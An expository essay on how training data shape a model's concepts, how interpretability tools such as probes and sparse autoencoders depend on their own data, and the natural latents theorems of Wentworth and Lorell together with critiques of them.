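# Whether alignment can rely on shared concepts when a model's concepts depend on its training data

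## How training data shape a model's concepts, and why alignment strategies depend on them

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. Several alignment strategies assume that a trained model has concepts much like human ones. If a model has a concept of deception, people might find it inside the model and watch for it. If it has a concept of human welfare, they might make that concept the model's goal. But a model learns its concepts from its training examples, and different examples could have given it different concepts. So a model's concept may match the human one on every training example and still differ from it in a case that nobody thought to include.

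An abstraction, or concept, is a summary that keeps only some of the information about a thing, and that a learner uses to predict or to sort cases. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, uses the example of a wheel. An atom-by-atom description would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a few large-scale properties, such as the wheel's shape and how it rotates, are enough to know how it will interact with other things. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth says the information worth keeping is whatever is relevant "far away" from the thing. Some summaries are much better than others. Erik, Leon and Lawrence write in *Natural Abstractions*, a survey and critique of Wentworth's work, that a summary that discards information at random will probably lose something crucial and keep a lot of useless detail.

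Many concepts are latent variables, quantities that a model does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. A doctor, for example, uses "flu" to explain a fever and a cough that occur together. Which latent variables are useful depends on which observations tend to occur together, and that depends on the training distribution, meaning the kinds of examples a learner was trained on and how often each kind appeared. Training-distribution relativity is the dependence of a learner's concepts on this distribution.

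A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to learn its value. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the suit of a card from a shuffled deck has 2, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Two variables share information when seeing one reduces the average number of bits needed to learn the other. The amount they share is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair.

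### Red and round

In a simple invented example, every object is red or green, and round or square. A learner sees two patches of each object, and each patch shows the object's colour and shape. The learner must predict one patch from the other.

In dataset A, red things are always round and green things are always square, in equal numbers. A patch can look only two ways, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. The second patch always matches the first, so the pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, and the patches share 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. In dataset B, colour and shape are independent, and all four combinations are equally common. Each patch has an entropy of 2 bits, as does the pair, so the patches share 2 bits. Half of the objects are red and half are round in both datasets, so the datasets differ only in how colour and shape are paired.

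Learner A, trained on dataset A, can predict perfectly with one latent variable whose two values are red-and-round and green-and-square. A separate variable for shape would not improve its predictions, so a learner under any pressure to use fewer variables will not learn one. Learner B needs separate variables for colour and shape, so it has two concepts where A has one.

Learner A's concept does not determine how to classify a red square. The probability of a red square in dataset A is zero, so the probability of either value given a red square is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Four different rules fit every object in dataset A: the learner could be sorting by colour, by shape, by whether an object is both red and round, or by whether it is red or round. More data of the same sort would not help, because every new object would also fit all four rules.

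Something other than the data must then determine which concept a model learns, and experiments with trained agents suggest what. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents by trial and reward to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most of the first 100 agents went for the gem. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, though their training had differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes the agent encounters. A yellow pixel is a mixture of red and green, and the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel or another, largely by chance.

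Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents on goals with a fixed colour and shape, then gave them choices between pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from all the training. Scores assigned to each object for each agent predicted the direction of about 90% of held-out preferences, although nothing in the training objective constrained those preferences. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after a later stage with a different goal. So behaviour can be orderly even where the training objective doesn't determine it, and that order can come from the network's design and training history. The two studies' disagreement over colour and shape is roughly what one would expect if the training task leaves that choice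 open.

These are small networks in toy mazes. A large language model's training data contain many red squares, at least in text, and the combinations missing from those data are much harder to list.

### Which concepts, which boundaries, which encoding

Learners A and B differ in which concepts they have, which is the simplest way for data to matter. Erik and colleagues mention a person who has never seen snow and so has no concept of it. Sensors can have the same effect as data. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of Wentworth's hypothesis, describes two hypothetical systems that watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first could be expected to form a concept of blue. A learner can still acquire a missing concept later, as when the person finally sees snow and learns the concept from very few examples.

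Two learners can also share a concept but draw its boundary in different places. Both may have the concept "round" but disagree about whether it covers a square with heavily rounded corners. Ordinary data often do little to prevent this. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) notes that people encounter few images intermediate between a cat and a dog, so most training images lie far from the boundary between the two, which makes learning easier. The scarcity of intermediate images also lets learners place the boundary differently without misclassifying any training examples. Changing how common each kind of object is can also move the boundary, even if no new kinds are added. Suppose a blob looks as much like a typical round thing as a typical square one. If the two shapes are equally common, the learner can only guess, but if nine objects in ten are round, "round" is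 the better guess.

Then there is encoding, the way a network lays out a concept in its activations (the numbers its units produce as it processes an input). Researchers often find that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study when that direction stays the same from one context to another, using shape and colour as their two latent variables. Take the average activations for red squares and subtract those for red circles: this gives the direction of shape among red things. Do the same for blue things and compare the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, α, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. For a simple linear network under certain symmetry assumptions, they prove that training ends at

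α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ is the ratio of how strongly the inputs vary with the particular combination of colour and shape to how strongly they vary with shape alone. ν_y is the same ratio for the targets that the network learns to produce. If both ratios are a quarter, α is 0.6; if either is zero, the directions are parallel. As α falls, a shape detector fitted only to red things makes more mistakes on blue ones. The network can still have a concept of shape when this happens, but arranged in a way that the detector misses.

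Which features occur together in the training data also affects how a model arranges them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes models with limited capacity that place an uncommon feature along the directions of the features it tends to appear with. This puts the feature near related ones, but the model captures little of what is particular to it.

Counting bits does not reveal differences in how information is encoded. Erik and colleagues give the extreme case of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo, even though its output contains every bit of the original. Two learners could therefore both have the two bits in dataset B without there being an easy way to translate between their encodings.

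### Reading concepts, and the tool's own data

How a model encodes its concepts matters most for interpretability-based oversight, which means supervising a model by examining its internal representations as well as its outputs. Two of the main tools for this are probes and sparse autoencoders.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a labelled concept. To build one for deception, researchers record the model's activations on honest and deceptive examples, then fit a classifier to tell the two groups apart. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. In a good probe, this sum tracks the probability that the concept is present.

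A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It needs no labels, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that the search starts without a list of properties to find. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the standard objective, which is to minimise the average of ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the activation, z holds the amounts of each dictionary entry and D turns those amounts back into an activation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A person or an automated system then has to work out what an entry stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

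That objective averages over activations from text that the tool's builder chooses. A probe likewise depends on its labelled examples. The data used to build the tool are therefore distinct from the data used to train the model, and either can cause a failure.

Suppose the model learned from dataset B and represents colour and shape separately, but the person building a probe for "round" has only objects from dataset A. A probe that responds to redness will classify all of those objects correctly but misclassify red squares. The model has the concept of roundness, so training the probe on better examples would fix the error. If the model instead learned from dataset A and formed only the merged concept, a probe builder with plenty of red squares may still find no separate shape variable to detect. Fixing that may require training the model further.

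Mueller and colleagues froze two language models and varied only how often positive sentiment and scientific subject matter occurred together in the sentences used to build the tools. Their probes' performance was stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. Because the models were frozen, the decline came from the tools' data. If two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions, though in theory a couple of exceptions are enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies the same limit for sparse autoencoders, whose objective cannot reliably separate features that always occur together in the activation data.

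Outside the laboratory, the two sources of failure are harder to tell apart. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. Directions fitted to the two labels nearly coincided, and pushing an image generator along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair such as moustaches. *ICON decomposition* attributes this to how a network's layers mix correlated concepts. But labels so closely correlated could produce nearly coinciding directions even in a network that kept the concepts separate.

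The concepts a sparse autoencoder finds can also depend on the tool's own assumptions. Wider sparse autoencoders tend to split a broad concept into narrower ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the method's objective produces such splits by itself, so they are not evidence that the network lacks the broad concept. The paper also derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Real sparse autoencoders meet these conditions on their own training data, but increasingly fail them as the test data differ more from the training data.

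### Pointing at concepts

The other family of strategies tries to use a model's concepts as goals. In value learning, a system learns what people value and acts on what it has learned. Its appeal is that nobody has to specify the things people care about, such as family and status, in terms of particles, which would be hopeless. According to AISafety.info, if a model already represents such things in a simple way, alignment becomes a matter of finding the right concept inside the model and forming a goal from it. Candidates include niceness, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), and human values as a whole.

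In practice, the pointing relies on a finite set of examples, ratings or rewards. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) frames the resulting problem in terms of learning theory. A learner sees a limited number of proxies for the intended objective, each with its own measure of error, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. The problem is how many proxies it must see before it does well on the others. Any guarantee depends on how well the whole family of proxies represents the objective, and on assumptions that connect the proxies the learner saw with the ones it did not. In the toy example, even a thousand proxies built from dataset A would not settle how to treat the red square.

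Reading and pointing both require the model's concept to agree with the human one in the cases where people will rely on it. For a deception probe, those cases are the deceptions a deployed model might attempt, which may differ greatly from the labelled examples. For value learning, they are the situations in which the system will act, some of which may exist only because of its earlier actions. Agreement on the training cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because learners A and B would agree about every object in dataset A.

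Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Wentworth thinks the physical world determines the important concepts, so capable learners in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same ones. Natural latents are an attempt to specify those concepts mathematically. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share concepts only to the extent that they share data, senses, constraints and goals. A third view is that the models people actually build learn from so much human data that their concepts will be close enough to human ones for practical purposes, whatever is true of minds in general.

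## The view that the physical world fixes the important concepts

If the physical world determines the important concepts, two learners who predict it equally well should end up sharing them, but equal predictions alone don't ensure this. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known: two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates the problem with two agents. Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a single biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a big, messy neural network. They would accept the same bets on the next number, but we can't tell from those bets whether Bob's network contains anything corresponding to the die's bias.

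Wentworth described a more extreme case to Daniel Filan in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP. A system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and still behave optimally, even though everything in between looked like noise.

Wentworth and Lorell reply that minds don't seem to differ this much in practice, and one of their main pieces of evidence is how quickly people learn words. A one-megabyte image has about 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and every way of sorting them into "dog" and "not dog" is a possible meaning of "dog". According to *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion to the paper, learning an arbitrary one of these meanings would take roughly 2^8,000,000 labelled examples, but people usually need between one and five. So learners must rule out nearly all the possible meanings before they hear the word, by noticing patterns in the world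 and building up a small stock of things that a word might name. Two people who have never met the same dog still agree on what "dog" means, so these patterns must show up in different samples.

The arithmetic shows that people share a short list of candidate meanings, but not where the list comes from. It could come from the physical world children grow up in, but they also share the same kind of eyes and brain. One reader of the essay pointed out that a child who learns "dog" from a handful of examples has already spent years learning about animals, heads and legs. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that neural networks contain concepts people can recognise, and that separately trained networks resemble one another. This evidence bears more directly on minds unlike ours, although many of those networks learned from data that people made.

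Wentworth thinks the physical world fixes the important concepts because little information survives over long distances. Things interact directly only with what is near them, so any influence on something far away has to pass through everything in between, and noise wipes out most of the detail on the way. His telephone theorem makes this precise for a chain of variables in which each depends on the one before. The information that later variables share with the first can never increase, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Any information that survives to a great distance must therefore be passing almost perfectly from one variable to the next. Most information about a patch of the world doesn't survive, so learners who need to predict distant things have only a few quantities worth tracking.

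### Mediation and redundancy

Natural latents are Wentworth and Lorell's attempt to define those quantities. Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ be the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk of the gas, and let X₂ be the same for another chunk some distance away. The latent variable Λ is the temperature. Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions.

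Mediation requires the two chunks to be independent once the temperature is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by inspecting the molecules of the other, because chaotic motion has scrambled any more detailed connection between them. The chunks have to be some way apart because neighbouring molecules still affect each other directly.

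Redundancy requires each chunk on its own to be enough to work out the temperature:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the two calculations. An equivalent statement is H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits still needed to learn Λ after seeing X₁.

A variable can easily meet one condition without the other. Temperature together with the exact position of one molecule in the first chunk satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because that position can't be recovered from the second chunk. A variable that records only whether the gas is above 50°C satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, because someone who knows only this can still learn a lot about one chunk by finding that the other is at 80°C. A natural latent meets both conditions, so it contains all the information the two chunks share and only that information.

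Real gases meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error ε, measured in bits. Redundancy holds to within ε if H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε. For mediation, they measure the error with the KL divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), which measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q and is zero only when they are identical. P is the actual joint distribution of Λ, X₁ and X₂, and Q is what it would be if mediation held exactly.

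Which quantities form a natural latent depends on which parts of the world are considered. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* extends its gas example to a piston that can expand, heat up and exchange gas with its surroundings. Separate chunks of gas inside the piston now share temperature, pressure and density. By the ideal gas law, any two of these determine the third, so any two carry the same information as all three, and the theory treats them all as the same latent. If two such pistons push against each other, their pressures become equal but their temperatures and densities may still differ, so pressure alone is the natural latent across both pistons.

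### The two theorems

The first theorem in the 2025 paper is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent, Λ′, is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams that keep track of the errors, but the exact case with two observables takes only a few lines. By redundancy, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any particular value of Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given that value, which is possible only if it doesn't vary. Each value of Λ therefore goes with exactly one value of Λ′.

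A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest possible redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other.

The second theorem concerns translation between agents. Alice and Bob have models M_A and M_B, with latents Λ_A and Λ_B. Both models make the same predictions about the observables X₁ and X₂, and each latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

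One direction follows from the first theorem. If Alice's latent is natural, then it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so Bob's latent determines hers.

For the other direction, suppose that Alice has her guarantee. Bob can use any mediator, including X₁ itself, because X₁ is trivially independent of X₂ once X₁ is known. Alice's guarantee covers this choice, so Λ_A must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so Λ_A must be a function of X₂ as well. Each observable alone therefore determines Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is natural.

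A Bob who uses X₁ as his latent is an odd learner, because in the gas example his "concept" would be a list of every molecule in one of the chunks. The proof has to cover him because Alice's guarantee must hold for every possible Bob. If Bob were known to have limited memory, for example, a weaker condition might be enough, and Wentworth and Lorell claim only that theirs is the most general one "absent further constraints".

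This example also shows that "translation" does not require Bob to have temperature as a separate concept. His latent determines the temperature because anyone with the list of molecules could calculate it, but he may never have done so. The stronger result, in which each latent determines the other, requires Bob's latent to be natural too.

### How much error the theorems tolerate

In one of the paper's examples, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and before flipping it she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which in effect records whether heads or tails was more common. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

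The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is almost redundant, because the two batches nearly always give the same one. Carol can calculate the first batch's median exactly from the first batch. If she has only the second, her average uncertainty about that median is 0.058 bits, which is small compared with the roughly 1 bit the median carries in total. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. Since 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, about 6% of the possible biases are too close to one half for Carol to tell which side they are on.

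In general, for two observables, the uncertainty in the redundant variable given the mediator is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The paper leaves as an exercise the proof that the uncertainty is at most 0.058 bits. One proof uses the fact that the second batch gives information about the first only through the bias, so knowing the bias must be at least as useful as having the second batch.

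The errors stay small in this example because each observable is a large batch. With just three flips of a biased coin, there is no natural latent. The bias mediates between the flips, but it can't be worked out from a single flip. A redundant variable would have to be recoverable from one flip, so it could hold at most one bit, in effect the result of that flip, which can't be recovered from the other two. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats dogs the same way. A single dog may have three legs, so the observables are large random groups of dogs, each of which gives a decent estimate of what dogs are generally like.

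Wentworth and Lorell have also studied stochastic natural latents, a looser kind that need not be an almost exact function of the observables. The looser definition matters for quantities such as a coin's bias, which can't be determined exactly from any finite number of flips, but its guarantees are less satisfying. When they posted *Natural Latents* on an online forum, they announced a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem was still open. The two theorems above don't depend on that proof, but without it, it is uncertain how many of the quantities that look natural informally meet the stricter definition the theorems use.

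### Where training data enter

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observables:

P(X₁, X₂ | M_A) = P(X₁, X₂ | M_B),

for every possible value of X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this Agreement on Observables, and the proof depends on it. Alice knows that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree, but she knows this according to her own predictions. Only because Bob's predictions are the same can she conclude that the two calculations always agree in his model as well.

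Training data matter here because a learner's predictions come from its data. The learners trained on datasets A and B fail the assumption, since one gives red squares a probability of zero and the other a quarter. The section "Whether the mathematical guarantees hold when two learners have seen different data" covers what happens to the guarantee in such cases.

Still, the assumption does not require both learners to see the same data. Two people can measure different samples of a gas and make the same predictions about it. They can also grow up with different dogs and form the same concept of a dog, as long as each meets enough of them and neither meets an unusual selection. Problems arise when the learners have seen different kinds of things, or have seen them with different frequency.

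A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* observed that AI systems can learn from variables that people learn little from. The reply was that Alice and Bob may learn from different sources and disagree about other parts of the world, as long as they agree about the part in question. So a person and a model that has read every chemistry journal could share the concept of temperature if they have the same expectations about chunks of gas.

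That is reasonable to expect for gases. It is much harder to establish for, say, conversations that might be deceptive, because the possible observations far outnumber what people could test. The theorem also requires the two agents to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and requires Bob's latent to account for everything that connects X₁ and X₂.

### Snow, vans and visiting aliens

On this view, all general learners share the capacity to form the same concepts once they encounter the relevant things, though each learner has only some of those concepts at any given time. A person with no concept of snow looks like a counterexample, since it shows that people who live in the same world can have different concepts. Defenders of the view reply that this person quickly learns the concept on finally seeing snow.

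*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay by someone studying Wentworth and Lorell's work, applies the same reasoning to aliens who land on Earth. They might arrive with none of our concepts, but if they looked around and their senses picked up some of the same information as ours, the essay's author would expect them to form some of the same concepts. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* compares forming concepts to taking books from a shelf that the environment has stocked, where learners may pick different books but can't write new ones.

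That essay also discusses human conventions, using vehicles as an example. If you plot every vehicle by its features, minivans form one cluster and pickup trucks another. Manufacturers could change these natural categories by building vehicles that fill the gap, but an observer can't change them by deciding to see the same vehicles differently. Similarly, people can change laws, but an alien studying a society would have to recognise the laws that its people, police and courts actually follow.

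A reader of the essay objected that the clusters depend on which features go into the plot, and that nobody would think to measure fur, barking and genomes without already having the concept of a dog. The reply was that the choice of features is indeed a separate problem, but that clusters like "dog" turn up under many different choices. Dogs stand out whether one sorts animals by genome or by appearance. That seems right for dogs, but it is less obvious for a concept like honesty, which has no equivalent of a genome.

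The reply from snow explains why learners' concepts can differ while the world stays the same, but it only partly reassures us about alignment. A model's environment is whatever its training data contain. The people who assemble a dataset can add or remove in-between vans without building any, and so change which clusters the model finds. Being able to learn a concept later also doesn't help much if the concept is needed now. Learner A could presumably pick up "round" after seeing a few red squares, but if a model lacks a concept of some kind of deception or harm, it may need that concept in the first case it encounters.

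### From human concepts to a model's internals

The view is attractive for alignment because it might give people a way to find their own concepts inside a model. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes an easier kind of interpretability, which reduces a network to a simpler equivalent circuit, from a harder and more valuable kind, which works out what the network's internals represent in the outside world. The theorems apply to the harder kind.

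In the example of Alice's die and Bob's network, if X₁ is the first 100 numbers and X₂ the next 100, the die's bias is approximately a natural latent over them. If a researcher looks inside the network and finds activations that mediate between the two batches, then by the first theorem those activations must encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If the researcher instead finds activations that can be predicted from either batch alone, the bias must contain nearly all the information in them, but they may hold only part of the information in the bias, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Activations that meet both conditions hold approximately the same information as the bias.

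A researcher using this method would look for internal variables that, once known, make two parts of the world independent, and that can be worked out from either part alone. The researcher would then use the theorems to establish which human concept those variables match. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't start from labelled examples of the concept. Wentworth said in the interview that if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, researchers should be able to find such concepts in neural networks, given the right mathematics and the knowledge of how to use it. They would have to test for independence across very large numbers of activations, which is far harder than in the die example.

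The hope for value learning is similar. A theory of which high-level things exist would greatly narrow the search for what a person values. Making a model pursue those things is a further problem, covered under "Whether a learned concept of human values can safely guide a powerful system".

This view depends on trained systems using natural latents, which the theorems don't prove. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that carries everything one part of the world reveals about another, so a predictor with limited capacity will tend to use it. It is also the most informative summary that a learner can recover from either part alone, so a system with missing or unreliable inputs will tend to track it too. The encrypting system in the interview behaved optimally but had no recognisable concepts, and Wentworth accepts that optimal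 behaviour is not enough to guarantee them. He expects training to provide the extra structure, because he thinks it favours solutions that still work when the data or the network's parameters change slightly.

Even the dog example doesn't fit the argument from limited capacity very well. The general properties of dogs include the typical dog genome, which is about 1.2 gigabytes. Hardly anyone knows any of it, and nobody could work it out by looking at dogs. People still seem to think of dogs as sharing general properties, most of which they have never learned. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* leaves open why this is useful.

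*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the conditions as "still a fairly low-level tool". It predicts that everyday concepts such as cars, trees and rolling will turn out to be more complicated structures, built from several latents that are natural over different things, and expresses the hope of proving similar guarantees for those structures. So the existing theorems cover temperature and the bias of a die much better than they cover most of the concepts people would want to find in an AI system.

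Language models raise a further difficulty. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* stresses that latents are particular to an environment, and that language models have mostly observed text and feedback from people, not the physical world directly. For such a model, X₁ and X₂ might be two distant passages of a book, which are likely to share a language, an author and a subject. None of these is much like the temperature of a gas, so the physical argument about noise and distance doesn't carry over in any simple way. A language model may well have a concept of temperature, but it will have learned it from how people write about temperature, so any match with the human concept depends a good deal on what those people wrote.

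### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's answer

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote the most detailed critique of this research programme, the 2023 survey *Natural Abstractions*. They were sympathetic to the general idea and wrote out the first full formal proof of the telephone theorem, but they found important pieces of the theory missing. The 2025 paper fills some of these gaps.

One of their objections was that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. The position of either one reveals which side, so that information is redundant. Physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles. Only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant, even though the particles are the same.

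Wentworth answered that the physical world has a strongly preferred way of being divided, into patches of space and time. An animal's senses don't deliver data that mixes the states of five distant patches. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but he argued that this makes no difference to what the patches share. One of the critics was not persuaded, replying that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable to use and that a long series of small local changes of description can add up to one that mixes many variables. The 2025 paper doesn't settle the matter, since it assumes that the two agents can agree on how to divide things up.

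Another objection was that the theorems don't account for how a mind encodes information, as the critics' scrambling function illustrates. Wentworth agreed entirely, and said that encoding had been his main work for the past month. But the 2025 theorems have the same limitation. They guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but not that the function is simple or that anyone could find it. In dataset B, for example, a learner might have a single variable with four values, one for each combination of colour and shape. Under the theory, this is the same latent as a pair of separate variables, although a researcher looking for "round" would find the separate variables much easier to work with.

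There has been more progress on a third complaint, that the early theorems described what happens at infinite distance, where useful concepts don't apply. For example, how fast a gear is turning matters to someone a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with this complaint too, and the 2025 theorems, with explicit error bounds, apply to finite systems such as Carol's 2,000 coin flips.

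The critics also worried that readers would take the theorems as evidence for more than they prove. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that distant parts of our universe are connected only by small summaries, but the critics pointed out that the telephone theorem doesn't show that the summaries are small. He conceded that he had been overexcited and had overstated the claim. The critics think that whether minds actually converge on the same concepts is mostly an empirical question, and that evidence for convergence has to come from examples and experiments.

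Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, the critics could find no major test of it. He replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. He said his aim for the time being was to get to the right answers quickly, and that a defensible proof for other people could wait until he had all the pieces.

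## The view that shared concepts come from shared data and shared pressures

Wentworth attributes similar concepts in separately trained networks to the networks' learning about the same world. The similarity could also come from their training data, which probably includes much of the same photographs and text, or from their designs and training methods, which tend to be alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity between language models to their shared architecture and data statistics, and rejects the idea that they are approaching a common model of reality.

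*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates three easily confused claims: that models share some structure, that this structure is accurate about the world, and that it is the fundamental structure of reality. Critics of the physical view mostly accept the first claim and doubt the last.

### Data that people chose

Margot Stakenborg, whose background is in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, made a detailed case for this position in 2026. She accepts that networks converge and would expect them to, given their data. A vision model learns from photographs of things people found worth photographing, and a language model learns from what people wrote about many of the same things. If both end up with a concept of a car, that concept reflects how people photograph, describe and think about cars.

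Human instruments narrow the data further. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, at frame rates that suit human perception, and microphones cover the range of human hearing. A civilisation with different senses and theories might build different instruments and compile very different datasets from the same world.

Stakenborg thinks current models are converging on a "basin of attractors". The phrase comes from the study of moving systems, where a ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, but a ball in another bowl ends up somewhere else. The basin depends on the size of the things in the data, the people who produced the data, and the biases that neural networks share, such as a preference for simple solutions. She expects other basins exist. A model trained only on cosmological data might organise its concepts around dark matter and the large-scale structure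 of the universe, and have no concept of a chair.

One reply is that even if a narrow dataset gives a model narrow concepts, a capable model trained on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together should arrive at one general set. Stakenborg answers that the combined data would be broader but would still contain only what people had measured. Satellites photograph the regions that people find interesting, at resolutions that people chose, and medical scans reflect the diagnostic categories of human medicine. She also doubts, for reasons that come from physics, that data from every scale would fit together into a single set of concepts.

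Stakenborg's point about instruments is true, but it isn't enough to support her conclusion. People's choice of instrument determines which questions they can answer, but it doesn't necessarily determine the answers. People chose to measure temperature with mercury thermometers, electrical resistors and the glow of hot metal, which rely on quite different effects yet give much the same temperatures. Her own example is the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists built partly because their theory predicted the Higgs boson and indicated where to look. They could still have found nothing there, and they had to measure the particle's mass because the theory didn't predict it.

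Testing whether a concept depends on the instrument requires changing the instrument and seeing whether the concept changes. Sometimes it does, as when a black-and-white camera leaves a system without a concept of blue. But a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis, replying to *Abstractions are not Natural*, pointed out that people can't see infrared or radio waves, yet came to use both concepts as their capabilities grew. People did this by building new instruments. A model that learns from a fixed dataset can't do that, so Stakenborg's point is stronger for such a model.

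Her other basins are also conjectures. Even if someone built a cosmological model with no concept of a chair, it would be a weak counterexample, because it would only lack the relevant data, like the person who has never seen snow. Two learners that had plenty of good data about the same things and still sorted them in incompatible ways would be a stronger counterexample.

### Coarse-graining and the joins between theories

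Stakenborg also challenges the physical view's best example, the gas. Entropy in physics depends on the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. Physicists get a finite number by coarse-graining, which means dividing the possible positions and velocities into cells and counting the cells. The entropy depends on the size of the cells, which the physics doesn't determine. Stakenborg concludes that the supposedly natural variables depend on a choice that different observers could make differently.

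The choice of cell size is fairly harmless because it affects the total entropy but cancels out of differences in entropy. Suppose a gas expands to twice its volume at the same temperature. Every molecule now has twice as many cells it could be in, whatever their size, so the entropy rises by one bit per molecule. Temperature depends only on how the entropy changes when the gas gains a little energy, so it doesn't depend on the cell size either.

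Some macroscopic quantities do depend on which differences an observer tracks. Suppose a partition separates two slightly different gases, one in each half of a box, at the same temperature and pressure. When the partition is removed, someone who can tell the gases apart will say that the entropy has risen by one bit per molecule, because each molecule has twice as much room, while someone who can't will say that it hasn't changed. Neither is wrong about anything they can measure. The theorems about natural latents allow for this by assuming that Alice and Bob are modelling the same observables. Stakenborg accepts the theorems but disputes the further claim that the important features of reality will generally satisfy their conditions.

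Some of her other points about gases don't seem to make anything depend on the observer. Many physicists explain why entropy increases towards the future by assuming that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy. This shows that the behaviour of a gas depends on more than the gas, but the early universe is the same for every observer. She also notes that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since radiation has a temperature but contains no molecules. This arguably supports the other side, because a gas and the radiation around it settle at the same temperature though their constituents are very different, and a natural latent only has to capture what parts of the world share.

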